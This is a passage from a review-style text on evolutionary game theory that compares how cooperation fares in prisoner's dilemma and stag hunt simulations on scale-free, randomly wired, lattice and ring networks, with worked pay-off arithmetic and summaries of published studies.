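Cooperating hubs are secure because their many cooperating neighbours give them a high pay-off. A member of the core with kc cooperating neighbours earns at least kc, while a neighbouring defector with n cooperating neighbours earns bn. The defector can therefore convert the member only if n exceeds kc/b. At b = 1.5, a defector needs more than 20 cooperating neighbours to convert a hub with 30, but a member with three can be put at risk by a defector with three.

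Links inside the core protect its members, but contact with individuals who switch strategies exposes them. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that a much smaller share of permanent cooperators had such contact on scale-free networks than on random ones. This result fits the feedback argument well, although it shows where cooperation lasts rather than how it got there.

In *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2017) started with populations in which everyone defected except individuals of one chosen degree. Each time a defector copied a cooperator, they recorded the degrees of both. In one set of runs, the first cooperators had 30 links each. Cooperation spread from an individual with more links to one with fewer in about 69 per cent of switches under a rule like that of 2005, and in about 98 per cent when individuals always copied their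 highest-earning neighbour.

Some of this would happen without any feedback, since neighbours on these networks had on average 1.6 times as many links as the individual itself. But under the rule like that of 2005, the cooperators whom defectors copied had on average 5.8 times as many links as the defectors who copied them, so who is linked to whom does not fully explain the direction of spread.

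Vilone and colleagues also found that high-degree cooperators could spread cooperation only if there were enough of them to form a connected cluster, which matches the stalled example. They argue that two cooperating hubs on their own would probably die out, whereas five or six would very probably form a cluster that could take over the network. However, their evidence comes from networks with even more unequal degrees than those of 2005. The degree distribution in the runs above had an exponent of 1.6, compared with 3 for a Barabási–Albert network, and cooperation expanded beyond its starting share only on networks with exponents below 3.

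### Defecting hubs that last

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) found, in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, that a defecting hub can last, although the feedback argument seems to imply that it must always fall. Their network grew during the game. Ten newcomers joined between successive rounds, each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and linked preferentially to individuals with high incomes instead of high degrees. They used the weak dilemma and the 2005 imitation rule, and growth stopped at 4,000 individuals with an average degree of 4.

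Defectors did well while the network was growing. A defecting hub still turned its neighbours into defectors, but new cooperators kept arriving to replace them, so the hub's income did not collapse. More surprisingly, some hubs kept defecting long after growth stopped and the supply of new cooperators ran out. At b = 2.2, most individuals with few links were cooperating within 10,000 time steps, but some hubs were still defecting after ten million. This almost never happened at low values of b but became rapidly more common as b rose.

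Cooperation was nevertheless high on these networks, even higher than on Barabási–Albert networks. It stayed high when Poncela and colleagues reassigned the strategies at random, but fell sharply when they reshuffled the links while keeping each node's degree the same. The high cooperation was therefore due to the pattern of links rather than the cooperators' positions at the end of growth.

The defecting hubs survived because they were rarely linked to cooperating hubs. Hubs with opposite strategies shared neighbours that had few links. To see why this arrangement can last, suppose a cooperating hub has 20 leaves that always cooperate and shares 30 other neighbours with a defecting hub. The two hubs are not linked, the shared neighbours have no other links, and b is again 1.5.

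If n of the 30 shared neighbours cooperate, the cooperating hub earns 20 + n and the defecting hub earns 1.5n. A shared neighbour earns 1 if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. Both hubs usually earn far more than that, so the shared neighbours copy whichever hub they happen to pick. Under the imitation rule, switches to cooperation and to defection balance when about 15 of the shared neighbours cooperate. The cooperating hub then earns about 35 and the defecting hub about 22.

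The defecting hub can never change in this example. It would have to copy a cooperating neighbour that earned more, but its cooperating neighbours earn 1, and even one of them gives the hub 1.5. It converts its neighbours to defection just as hub B did, but the other hub keeps converting them back. *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation* (2008) analyses this kind of arrangement, the dipole model, in which two unlinked hubs with fixed, opposite strategies compete for the neighbours they share.

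Poncela and colleagues found similar structures in the networks they had grown. Defecting hubs were linked mainly to cooperators with few links, while cooperating hubs were linked to one another as well as to many individuals with few links. Cooperators and defectors of the same degree also had similar incomes, which slowed imitation further.

A defecting hub can thus persist if it keeps gaining cooperating neighbours and is not linked to a richer cooperator. Both conditions are harder to meet on a Barabási–Albert network, where no new nodes join during the game and the largest hubs tend to be linked to one another. A defecting hub there usually has a cooperating hub to copy, and cooperation collapses in simulations that remove the links between hubs.

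## Unequal degrees and links between hubs

Removing the links between hubs reduces cooperation, but not to the level seen on a ring. Unequal degrees and links between hubs, which arise together on Barabási–Albert networks, therefore seem to contribute separately to cooperation.

### The 2005 comparisons

The two 2005 papers tried to separate the properties by altering the network while keeping z = 4 and the weak prisoner's dilemma.

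Randomly shuffling the links while keeping each individual's number of links fixed preserves the unequal degrees but removes the pattern of connections produced by network growth. On the shuffled networks, cooperation stayed high when the temptation to defect, b, was low, but fell below the Barabási–Albert level as b rose.

Growth without preferential attachment removes the power-law degree distribution. In such a network of 10,000 individuals with m = 2, the oldest has about 20 links (2(1 + ln 10,000)) instead of 200. On these networks too, cooperation persisted at low b but declined sooner than on Barabási–Albert networks as b rose to high values.

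Santos and his co-authors also deleted the links between hubs. Cooperation dropped notably but stayed higher than on networks where all nodes have equal or nearly equal degrees.

In the remaining network, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the individuals at both ends, forming a triangle. Individuals with more links are more likely to be at an end of the chosen one, so newcomers still favour hubs, and the degrees still follow a power law. Nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 2.

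| Network (z = 4) | What changes | Low temptation | High temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert | – | Nearly everyone cooperates | Cooperators remain the majority over most of the range |
| Same degrees, random wiring | The pattern left by growth disappears | Cooperation stays high | Less than on Barabási–Albert networks |
| Growth without preference | The power law and the largest hubs disappear | Cooperation stays high | Less than on Barabási–Albert networks |
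| Hub-to-hub links deleted | Hubs lose direct contact | Cooperation mostly survives | A marked drop, but still more than on rings |
| Growth with triangles | Neighbours are often linked to each other | Nearly everyone cooperates | Nearly everyone cooperates up to b = 2 |
| Ring | Everyone has the same degree | Cooperation disappears early | None |

When b is low, then, cooperators do well on any of these networks with clearly unequal degrees. The wiring matters when b is high.

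### The same degrees with different wiring

Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, repeated the shuffling test on networks of 4,000 individuals. Cooperation was again lower than on Barabási–Albert networks, but it persisted up to higher values of b than on random networks. High-degree individuals were still the most likely to cooperate.

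The shuffled networks lacked a secure core of cooperators. For b between 1.2 and 1.9, most individuals kept switching strategies. Permanent cooperators were scarcer than on Barabási–Albert or random networks, and they sometimes formed several separate clusters instead of one, which left more of them exposed to defectors.

Poncela and colleagues also derived an equation for randomly wired networks by assuming that everyone has the same share of cooperating neighbours. To convert a defector, a cooperator then still needs more than b times as many links as the defector has, but a defector can convert a cooperator if it has more than 1/b times as many links as the cooperator. At b = 1.5, a cooperator needs at least seven links to convert a defector with four, while a defector needs only three to convert a cooperator with four. With Barabási–Albert degrees and random wiring, roughly a third of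 an individual's neighbours have at least seven links, and three quarters have at least three.

These odds favour defectors, and the equation does not reproduce the cooperation that the simulations reached from a random start. It does predict lasting cooperation if everyone above a certain degree starts as a cooperator. So unequal degrees can preserve cooperation once cooperators occupy the hubs, but how cooperators come to occupy them depends on local differences that the equation averages out.

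Random wiring is a mild test of the role of links between hubs, because it leaves many of them in place. In a network of 10,000 nodes with average degree z = 4, two hubs with 100 links each still have about a one in four chance of being linked (100 × 100/40,000). Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, found almost no correlation between the degrees of neighbours across Barabási–Albert networks, so whatever random wiring removes is too slight to show up in a network-wide average.

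Li and colleagues kept the hubs much further apart in a "structured" scale-free network, which they compared with the Barabási–Albert network. The two have the same degree distribution but grow differently. With z = 4, only two individuals at a time in the structured network can receive new links. Each newcomer links to both and becomes able to receive links itself, and then one of the three loses that ability, most probably one with few links. This produces a long chain of tight clusters. The shortest path between two individuals with more than 50 links passes through over 100 others on average, compared with slightly more than one on a Barabási–Albert network.

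Up to b = 1.4, everyone cooperated here too. Beyond that, cooperation declined rapidly on the structured network, and at b = 2 it was half as common as on the Barabási–Albert network. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues placed ten individuals between a cooperating hub and a defecting hub. These individuals kept switching strategies, and the defecting hub never had a richer cooperator to copy.

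### Too many links between hubs

In *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) found that more links between hubs do not necessarily mean more cooperation. They started from Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 individuals with z = 4 and repeatedly swapped the ends of two links, which changes who is linked to whom without changing anyone's degree. They used the same game and imitation rule as the 2005 study.

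The score for how strongly hubs link to hubs is the sum, over all links, of the product of the degrees at the two ends, divided by the largest sum possible for those degrees. The networks scored between 0.3 and almost 1. Cooperation was highest at scores of about 0.35 to 0.45 and poor near 1. At b = 1.31, hubs in high-scoring networks mostly defected.

Nath and colleagues point out that a link between two hubs works both ways, so a defecting hub can use it to convert a cooperating one. Dense linking between hubs also weakens the feedback that normally lowers a defecting hub's pay-off. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours at b = 1.5, all its low-degree neighbours have copied it, and half of its hub neighbours cooperate. If ten of the 50 are hubs, it earns 7.5 as a defector and 45 as a cooperator. If 40 are hubs, it earns 30 whether it defects or cooperates.

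Another problem with the high-scoring networks is that, because the degrees are fixed, every extra link between hubs replaces links from those hubs to individuals of low degree. About half the population of a Barabási–Albert network with m = 2 has only two links. Near the top of the scale, these individuals must be linked mostly to each other rather than to hubs. Part of the collapse there is therefore probably due to hubs losing followers.

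Nath and colleagues found that the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs peaked at a score of 0.4, the same score at which cooperation peaked. Their suggestion that hubs and the links between them might not be responsible for cooperation therefore goes too far. Their result is better read as a limit on the 2005 finding: hubs need some contact with one another, but also many neighbours of low degree.

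*Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (2009) reports that links between individuals of similar degree also inhibited cooperation in a public goods game, where members of a group choose whether to contribute to a common pot. Who links to whom seems to matter less on networks that keep changing. *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) concludes that it is secondary on such networks, and that unequal degrees are the main influence on the outcome. Deliberately removing hubs reduced cooperation most, while random removal rarely hit a hub.

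The effect of links between hubs also depends on the rest of the model. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016), individuals compared pay-offs from a single random encounter instead of their total pay-offs. Scale-free networks then had no advantage over networks with equal degrees, but strong linking between individuals of similar degree raised cooperation somewhat. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied an updating rule under which unequal degrees usually hinder cooperation. When ties between hubs were weakened and ties between individuals with few links were strengthened, unequal networks supported cooperation better than equal ones. Wang, Yi and colleagues tested this effect on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones.

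### Triangles

The triangle-forming network of 2005 did at least as well as the Barabási–Albert network up to b = 2, but it also grew differently. Assenza and colleagues varied the number of triangles while keeping the degree distribution the same. Their networks of 5,000 individuals grew by preferential attachment, except that a newcomer, after its first link, could link to a neighbour of the individual it had just joined. The more often newcomers did this, the higher the clustering (the probability that two neighbours of the same individual are linked), which ranged from about 0 to 0.65. Each newcomer brought three links, so z was 6 and the results are not directly comparable with those for z = 4.

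With clustering at 0.65, nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 2, whereas without clustering cooperation declined steadily over the same range. Cooperation on the highly clustered networks then collapsed between b = 2 and b = 2.5, falling to 5 per cent at b = 2.4. Without clustering, it did not fall that low until b = 2.8.

Both effects involve the low-degree individuals around a hub. Without triangles, many of them depend on hubs for their income. If they are also linked to each other, they earn some income from one another and can keep cooperating even when their hub briefly defects. But on unclustered networks, defectors take over low and intermediate degrees first and the hubs last, and a few hubs can keep cooperating at high temptation. On highly clustered networks, defectors spread through all degrees at about the same time, so cooperation does not last longer on the hubs.

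High clustering does not make up for missing links between hubs. The structured network of Li and colleagues has a clustering coefficient of about 0.83, higher than any that Assenza's team tried, but cooperators still did worse there than on Barabási–Albert networks.

The few triangles in Barabási–Albert networks may still help cooperation. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues argue that permanent cooperators need closed loops, in which each member has several cooperating neighbours. They cite scaling formulas in which the number of triangles is of the order of (ln N)³ on a Barabási–Albert network and (z − 1)³ on a random one. For 4,000 individuals and z = 4, these formulas give about 570 triangles on the Barabási–Albert network and 27 on the random one.

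### How large the hubs must be

Few people could keep up with 200 contacts in every round, so Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco also tried limiting the maximum degree to 60, 40 and 20. Cooperation collapsed only when the maximum fell below about 20.

By Barabási and Albert's formula, roughly 11 individuals in an uncapped network of 10,000 have more than 60 links, 25 have more than 40, and 100 have more than 20. The very largest hubs are therefore dispensable. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which twice as many links were enough for a cooperator to out-earn a defector. About 96 per cent of the population has ten links or fewer, so an individual with 20 links has at least twice as many as almost everyone else.

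The success of cooperation in populations of 128 also fits, since their largest hubs, with about 23 links, are just above the point of collapse. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007), Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues enlarged the population while keeping the average degree at 4. Cooperation increased, which they attribute to the higher maximum degree. Large hubs therefore still help cooperation, even if it can survive without them.

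### When more inequality stops helping

The same 2007 study tested whether cooperation needs a full power-law degree distribution. In its networks of 2,000 individuals with z = 4, newcomers made some of their links preferentially and the rest at random. Varying the mixture gave a series of networks from random to Barabási–Albert. Cooperation rose smoothly along the series, with no threshold. Even the modest inequality of degree in a random network helps, since cooperators do better there than on randomly wired networks where everyone has the same degree.

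Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, seem to contradict this. They grew networks of 1,000 individuals, also with z = 4, in which newcomers preferred to link to older individuals. The parameter α set the strength of this preference, from none at α = 0 to very strong at α = 1.25. The pay-offs were T = λ and S = 1 − λ, so a higher λ means a harsher dilemma, and the game belongs to the same family as the two 2024 games. Individuals also sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned less.

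Each combination of α and λ was simulated 10,000 times. Most simulations ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so the average share of cooperators was close to the probability that cooperation won. As α rose, cooperators could win in harsher dilemmas. But the range of λ in which they almost always won was widest for α between 0.6 and 0.9, at least when pay-off differences had a fairly weak influence on copying.

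The two studies measured different things. In an invented example, cooperation on one network wins every run up to λ = 1.3 and none above it. On a second, more unequal network, it wins every run up to λ = 1.2 and half the runs from there to λ = 1.6. Averaged over λ from 1 to 1.6, cooperation wins 50 per cent of the runs on the first network and 67 per cent on the second. The second network has the higher average, and cooperation can win there in harsher dilemmas, but cooperation is certain up to a higher λ on the first.

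The outcome becomes less certain because a few individuals come to decide it. Pinheiro and Hartmann found that, in the range where either strategy could win, the final result correlated strongly with the starting strategies of individuals with more than two thirds of the maximum degree. Everyone else's starting strategies were weak predictors. When starting strategies are random, chance therefore has a greater effect on the outcome in networks that depend more on a few hubs.

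The studies also covered different ranges of inequality. In large networks of the kind that Pinheiro and Hartmann used, the exponent of the degree distribution is (1 + α)/α. The Barabási–Albert exponent of 3 corresponds to α = 0.5, and their best range for cooperation, α = 0.6 to 0.9, corresponds to exponents from about 2.7 down to 2.1. Their "intermediate" networks are therefore more unequal than the Barabási–Albert network, where the 2007 series ended. Up to the inequality of a Barabási–Albert network, more inequality favours cooperation in both studies.

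### How much each property explains

At low temptation, unequal degrees can account for the whole gain in cooperation over rings. The hubs in the structured network of Li and colleagues were hardly linked to each other, yet everyone cooperated up to a temptation of b = 1.4, whereas cooperators on rings with z = 4 disappear at a small temptation.

At b = 2, the other end of the range, rings have no cooperators, and the structured network has half as many as the Barabási–Albert network. This suggests that unequal degrees provide roughly half the gain over rings and contact between hubs the other half, but the split could be off in either direction. The structured network has many triangles, which may have raised cooperation and made unequal degrees look more important than they are. Its long chain also separates all nodes, not just the hubs, so some of its shortfall from the Barabási–Albert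 network may be due to distance in general.

Deleting the links between hubs and shuffling the wiring both leave cooperation between its levels on Barabási–Albert networks and on networks with nearly equal degrees. The two results suggest a similar division of the effect between unequal degrees and links between hubs. Unequal degrees are the more basic property, because without them there are no hubs to link.

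## The stag hunt, and the need for enough cooperators at the start

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Universal cooperation and universal defection are therefore both stable in a well-mixed population, which could reach either state.

A well-mixed population that starts with equal shares of cooperators and defectors ends up cooperating if S is above T − 1 and defecting if S is below it. Rousseau's stag hunt, with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, lies exactly on the line S = T − 1. A network helps cooperation in the stag hunt if cooperators can take over in games below this line.

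### Four populations compared

In 2006 Santos and colleagues simulated the whole plane of T and S in four kinds of population, each with 10,000 individuals. One was well-mixed, and the other three were networks with z = 4. In the first network, degrees varied only mildly, and very high degrees were as rare as extreme values in a bell curve. The second was a Barabási–Albert network with its links shuffled but every degree unchanged, and the third was an unaltered Barabási–Albert network.

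The well-mixed population behaved as the replicator equation predicts. Even on the mildly unequal networks, cooperators survived in some games below the line. On the randomly wired scale-free networks, they also survived there, but alongside defectors. On the unaltered Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators eliminated defectors in the games where the two had coexisted under random wiring.

Santos and colleagues attribute these results to two opposing effects. Links between distant parts of a network make it hard for cooperators to form compact clusters, which hurts them when S is negative. Unequal degrees let cooperators succeed through hubs instead, which more than makes up for the loss. On unaltered Barabási–Albert networks, the hubs are linked to one another, so cooperators who occupy them also form something like a cluster.

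As in the prisoner's dilemma, a strongly negative S remained a serious obstacle on all these networks.

### Why a negative S is the main threat

At a random start, about half of a hub's k neighbours cooperate. A cooperating hub then earns k(1 + S)/2 and a defecting hub earns kT/2, so the cooperating hub earns more only if S is above T − 1. The boundary S = T − 1 is the same as in a well-mixed population. Below it, defecting hubs earn more at first, and cooperation can win only if copying reverses this difference.

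Copying can do that when S is not too low. For example, at T = 0.5 and S = −0.6, just below the line, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 10, while a defecting hub with the same mix of neighbours earns 12.5. Both earn far more than an individual with four neighbours, so both attract imitators. If each hub converts ten neighbours to its own strategy, the cooperating hub earns 26 and the defecting hub 7.5.

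A hub that switches to cooperation while its neighbours defect has more difficulty remaining a cooperator in the stag hunt than in the weak prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two linked hubs, hub B copied hub A after all 49 of B's leaves had become defectors. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, B then earned 1 and had a 0.65 per cent chance per generation of returning to defection. With the pay-offs of Rousseau's hunters, B earns 1 from A but loses 0.5 to each leaf, for a total of −23.5. Each leaf earns 0.5. B picks a leaf in 49 generations out of 50 and copies it with probability 24/75, so its chance of returning to defection is about 31 per cent per generation.

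B would need 18 cooperators among its 50 neighbours for its leaves to start copying it. Raising T from 0.5 to 0.9 does not change that number, because T affects only the small income of each leaf. Raising S from −0.5 to −0.1 cuts the number to six, because B receives S from every defecting neighbour.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) concludes that hubs help cooperation only when a cooperator gains from every additional neighbour, whatever that neighbour does, and hence mainly in the snowdrift game, where S is above zero. This is too strict, because a cooperating hub has a positive pay-off whenever the share of cooperators among its neighbours exceeds −S/(1 − S). This threshold is one sixth at S = −0.2 and one third at S = −0.5. Hubs can therefore still help cooperation when S is negative, but whether they do depends on how many of their neighbours already cooperate.

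### Regular networks can do better than hubs

The gain in cooperation from unequal degrees in the stag hunt appears smaller when compared with other networks than with a well-mixed population. In the published version of their study of spatial structure, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) averaged the final share of cooperators over the whole stag hunt square. They used the 2006 imitation rule, 10,000 individuals and equal starting shares of cooperators and defectors. Everyone in their networks had the same degree, with links either random or arranged in a square lattice. They reported the matching figure for Barabási–Albert networks with z = 8 in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009).

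| Population | Average cooperation in the stag hunt, z = 4 | Average cooperation in the stag hunt, z = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal degrees, random links | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Square lattice | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Barabási–Albert network | – | 0.62 |

The well-mixed value is 0.5, because the line S = T − 1 cuts the square in half. At z = 8, Barabási–Albert networks therefore improve on a well-mixed population by about 0.12, and half of that gain already appears on networks with equal degrees and random links. The gain on the lattice is 0.33. The order is different in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation averages 0.13 on the Barabási–Albert networks and 0.04 on the lattice. Both figures are low because defection takes over in most of that square.

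The lattice does so well because of its triangles. When each individual has four neighbours, none of those neighbours are linked to each other, but when each has eight, 43 per cent of the pairs of neighbours are linked. Roca and colleagues explain the effect by considering the share of cooperators in each individual's neighbourhood instead of the share in the whole population. In one of their runs, with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, the well-mixed threshold x* was 65 per cent. A well-mixed population starting with 50 per cent cooperators would end in defection, but on the lattice with eight neighbours everyone came to cooperate.

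At a random start, about 14 per cent of individuals on that lattice have at least six cooperators among their eight neighbours. With exactly six, a cooperator earns 4.7 and a defector 3.9, so cooperating earns more there, although it does not on average. When a defector next to such a cooperator copies it, the new cooperator is also linked to several of the same cooperators, because the lattice has many triangles. Its own neighbourhood then favours cooperation too, and the cluster can grow. Barabási–Albert networks have few triangles, so they give cooperators little of this protection.

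These stag hunt simulations do not include the comparison with rings that was clear in the prisoner's dilemma. The closest result is a proof in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) that, in the stag hunt, imitation on a cycle, where everyone has two neighbours, quickly leads to total cooperation or total defection.

Arithmetic at the border between a long row of cooperators and a long row of defectors suggests what to expect on rings under the 2006 rule. On a cycle, the last cooperator earns 1 + S and the first defector earns T, so cooperators advance if S is above T − 1, the same condition as in a well-mixed population. With z = 4, three links cross the border, and the cooperators' pay-off advantages across them add up to 7 + 5S − 5T. This sum is positive if S is above T − 1.4, which holds in 82 per cent of the stag hunt square.

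That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that cooperators already occupy a long row. The same calculation for a straight border on the four-neighbour lattice predicts that cooperators have the advantage in every stag hunt, yet their average in the simulations was only 0.68. However, a ring with z = 4 has triangles, which this lattice lacks. The advantage of hubs over rings in the prisoner's dilemma therefore may not extend to the stag hunt.

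The stag hunt average also depends on the copying rule. If everyone copies the highest-earning neighbour, the average at z = 8 rises to 0.91 on random networks with equal degrees and 0.95 on the lattice, but only to 0.64 on Barabási–Albert networks. Unequal degrees therefore hinder cooperation under that rule. On Barabási–Albert networks, Roca and colleagues found a higher average, 0.81, when individuals followed each of the two rules with probability one half than when they followed either rule alone.

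### How a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt

Even when every pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a population with hubs can have a threshold, as in a stag hunt, above which cooperation spreads and below which it dies out. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, showed this with a measure they call the average gradient of selection.

In their model, one randomly chosen individual updates at a time. It picks a neighbour at random and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in total pay-offs, though it can also copy someone who earned less. For individual i, with degree ki and total pay-off Pi, the chance of switching strategy when its turn comes is

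pi = (1/ki) Σ 1/(1 + e^(−β(Pm − Pi))),

where the sum runs over the neighbours m who use the other strategy, and β sets how strongly pay-offs affect copying. Adding up these chances over the defectors, subtracting the total for the cooperators and dividing by the population size N gives

G = (Σ pi over defectors − Σ pi over cooperators)/N.

G is the chance that the next update adds a cooperator minus the chance that it removes one. If G is positive, cooperation tends to spread.

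In a well-mixed population G depends only on the number of cooperators, but on a network it also depends on where they are. For example, suppose that in the network of two linked hubs, under the 2005 rule with b = 1.5, hub A and its 49 leaves cooperate while hub B and its leaves defect. Half the population then cooperates. The only possible change is that B copies A, and the expected gain is 0.013 cooperators per generation. If the two sets of leaves exchange strategies, half the population still cooperates, but B's 49 leaves all copy B in the next generation.

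Pinheiro and colleagues therefore averaged G over very many situations with the same share of cooperators. They ran 20 million simulations on 1,000 networks of each type, with 1,000 individuals per network and z = 4, starting from every possible number of cooperators. Their prisoner's dilemma had T = B and S = 1 − B, a family that includes the two 2024 games.

In a well-mixed population, G is negative at every share of cooperators. The averages on networks have a different shape:

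- **Equal degrees.** G is negative when cooperators are very rare, positive over a middle range and negative again above it. The population drifts towards the upper end of the positive range and stays near it for a long time, so cooperators and defectors coexist, as in the snowdrift game.
- **Barabási–Albert networks.** G is negative up to a much higher share of cooperators and then positive almost all the way to full cooperation. The population tends towards one extreme or the other, as in the stag hunt.

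The lower threshold is higher on Barabási–Albert networks because isolated cooperators have to take over hubs before they can spread, and an isolated cooperator on a hub earns very little. Once cooperators occupy the hubs, their neighbours copy them so often that the upper resting point moves close to full cooperation. This agrees with Pinheiro and Hartmann's later finding that most runs on unequal networks end with everyone using the same strategy.

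Coexistence on networks with equal degrees is limited. The share of cooperators at which the population settles falls as B rises, and the example that Pinheiro and colleagues followed over time was a very weak dilemma, with B = 1.01. At B = 1.1875, the 2024 baseline, cooperation disappeared on a ring with z = 4.

The threshold on Barabási–Albert networks also moves during a run. When cooperators are placed at random at the start, they have no more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, so G is negative and cooperation declines. As neighbours copy one another, cooperators become surrounded by other cooperators and the threshold falls. The outcome depends on whether the threshold falls below the share of cooperators before too few are left. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs with B = 1.25, both starting from 50 per cent cooperators. In the first, the share of cooperators stayed high long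 enough to end up above the threshold, and everyone cooperated. The share never rose above the threshold in the second run, and everyone defected.

A threshold taken from the average gradient is therefore a guide to the typical run, and no fixed starting share of cooperators guarantees success. The threshold still predicts that, on Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation should fail if too few individuals cooperate at the start, and that the number needed should rise as the dilemma becomes harsher.

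### Starting with fewer cooperators

The 2005 and 2006 simulations could not test this prediction because they all began with half the population cooperating. The 2024 replication varied the starting share. In *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, the baseline game (T = 1.1875, S = −0.1875) led to nearly full cooperation when 5,000 of the 10,000 individuals started as cooperators. With the rest of the model unchanged, cooperation remained very low when 2,000 started as cooperators, and most runs ended with no cooperation when only 1,000 did.

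The income of a cooperating hub explains much of the difference. The table shows this income for a hub with 100 neighbours, if cooperators are as common among them as in the population. It also shows the expected number of cooperators among the roughly 100 individuals with more than 20 links.

| Starting share of cooperators | Cooperators with more than 20 links | Cooperating neighbours of the hub | Total pay-off of the hub if it cooperates | Outcome in the 2024 baseline |
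|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | −6.9 | Mostly no cooperation |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 5.0 | Very little cooperation |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 40.6 | Nearly everyone cooperates |

By the earlier calculation, the hub needs 17 cooperating neighbours in this game to be worth copying. If 10 per cent of players cooperate at the start, it has too few from the outset. At 20 per cent it has only three more than it needs, and defectors usually gain ground in the first generations. At 50 per cent it can lose 33 cooperating neighbours and still be worth copying.

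Cooperation collapsed in the harsher 2024 game even when cooperators and defectors started in equal numbers. This fits the prediction that a harsher dilemma requires a larger starting share of cooperators, but it does not show whether cooperation would have survived had a large majority cooperated at the start. The starting share should matter less in the weak dilemma of 2005, where two cooperating neighbours are enough for the hub.

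The overall share of cooperators is also a crude measure of how well they are placed. The runs of Vilone and colleagues suggest that a few cooperators on linked hubs may succeed where a larger number scattered at random would fail. Under random placement, cooperators occupy hubs only in proportion to their share of the population, which is why a low starting share is so damaging.

The starting share of cooperators also matters on lattices, but how much depends on the copying rule. Roca and colleagues began runs with one third, one half and two thirds cooperators on the lattice with eight neighbours. Under the 2006 rule, cooperation won in a larger part of the stag hunt square when more individuals cooperated at the start. At each starting share, it did better than in a well-mixed population. When everyone copied the highest-earning neighbour, the starting share made almost no difference.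 Under that rule, a two-by-three block of cooperators can take over the whole lattice if the pay-offs allow it to grow at all. If one third of 10,000 individuals, chosen at random, cooperate at the start, about 27 such blocks are expected.

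## Total pay-off or pay-off per contact

Hubs attract imitators in the 2005 model because individuals compare total pay-offs, which tend to rise with the number of games played. If they compared pay-offs per contact, playing more games would bring no advantage.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, a cooperating hub might have 20 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate. One of its defecting neighbours might have four neighbours, two of whom cooperate.

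| Measure | Cooperating hub | Defector | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay-off | 12 | 3 | If the defector picks the hub, it copies it with probability 0.3 |
| Pay-off per contact | 0.6 | 0.75 | If the hub picks the defector, it copies it with probability 0.1 |

(Pay-offs per contact never differ by more than T − S, so the imitation rule no longer needs the larger degree in its denominator.)

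The direction of copying reverses even though the hub has a larger share of cooperating neighbours than the defector. If the shares were equal, the defector would earn b times as much per contact as the hub, whatever their degrees.

In the earlier example of two linked hubs, hub B could turn its defecting leaves back into cooperators once it had a second cooperating hub as a neighbour. With pay-offs per contact it never can, because each defecting leaf earns 1.5 and no cooperator earns more than 1. Hub A can now switch to defection too. If one of its 49 leaves defects, A earns 0.96 per contact and the leaf earns 1.5, so A copies the leaf with probability 0.36 whenever it picks that leaf. With total pay-offs, A would earn 48 and would not copy the leaf.

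Individuals with few neighbours are also more likely to get a very high pay-off per contact by chance, because an average over a few games varies more than an average over many. When half the population cooperates at random, a defector with two neighbours has a one in four chance of getting the highest possible pay-off per contact, which requires all its neighbours to cooperate. For a defector with 20 neighbours, the chance is about one in a million.

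### Simulations with pay-offs per contact

In a 2006 article in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology, Santos and Pacheco pointed out that dividing each individual's total pay-off by its number of interactions affects their result. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* quotes the remark and shows how large the effect is. In the 2024 baseline game, total pay-offs had led to nearly full cooperation, but cooperation quickly dropped to a very low level when individuals compared pay-offs per contact. When each individual's pay-off came from a single game with one random neighbour, everyone defected after a few generations.

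In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang (2005) ran the weak dilemma on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 individuals with z = 4. With pay-offs per contact and proportional imitation, cooperators almost disappeared once b exceeded 1.4. With total pay-offs, cooperation dominated up to b = 2, as in the original study.

Wu and colleagues also tried pay-offs per contact with two other copying rules. When everyone copied the neighbour with the highest pay-off, cooperation fell quickly as b rose and stayed low over a wide range. When individuals sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned less, cooperators died out completely above a certain b. All three rules gave broadly similar results on random networks where everyone had four neighbours. They concluded that scale-free structure may not be the crucial factor in cooperation. This is fair for pay-offs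 per contact, but their own runs with total pay-offs show that it does not hold in general.

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on Barabási–Albert scale-free networks*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2007) studied several copying rules at an average degree of 8, with individuals updating either all at once or one at a time. Izquierdo and colleagues list this article among six studies in which averaging pay-offs over contacts severely undermined cooperation.

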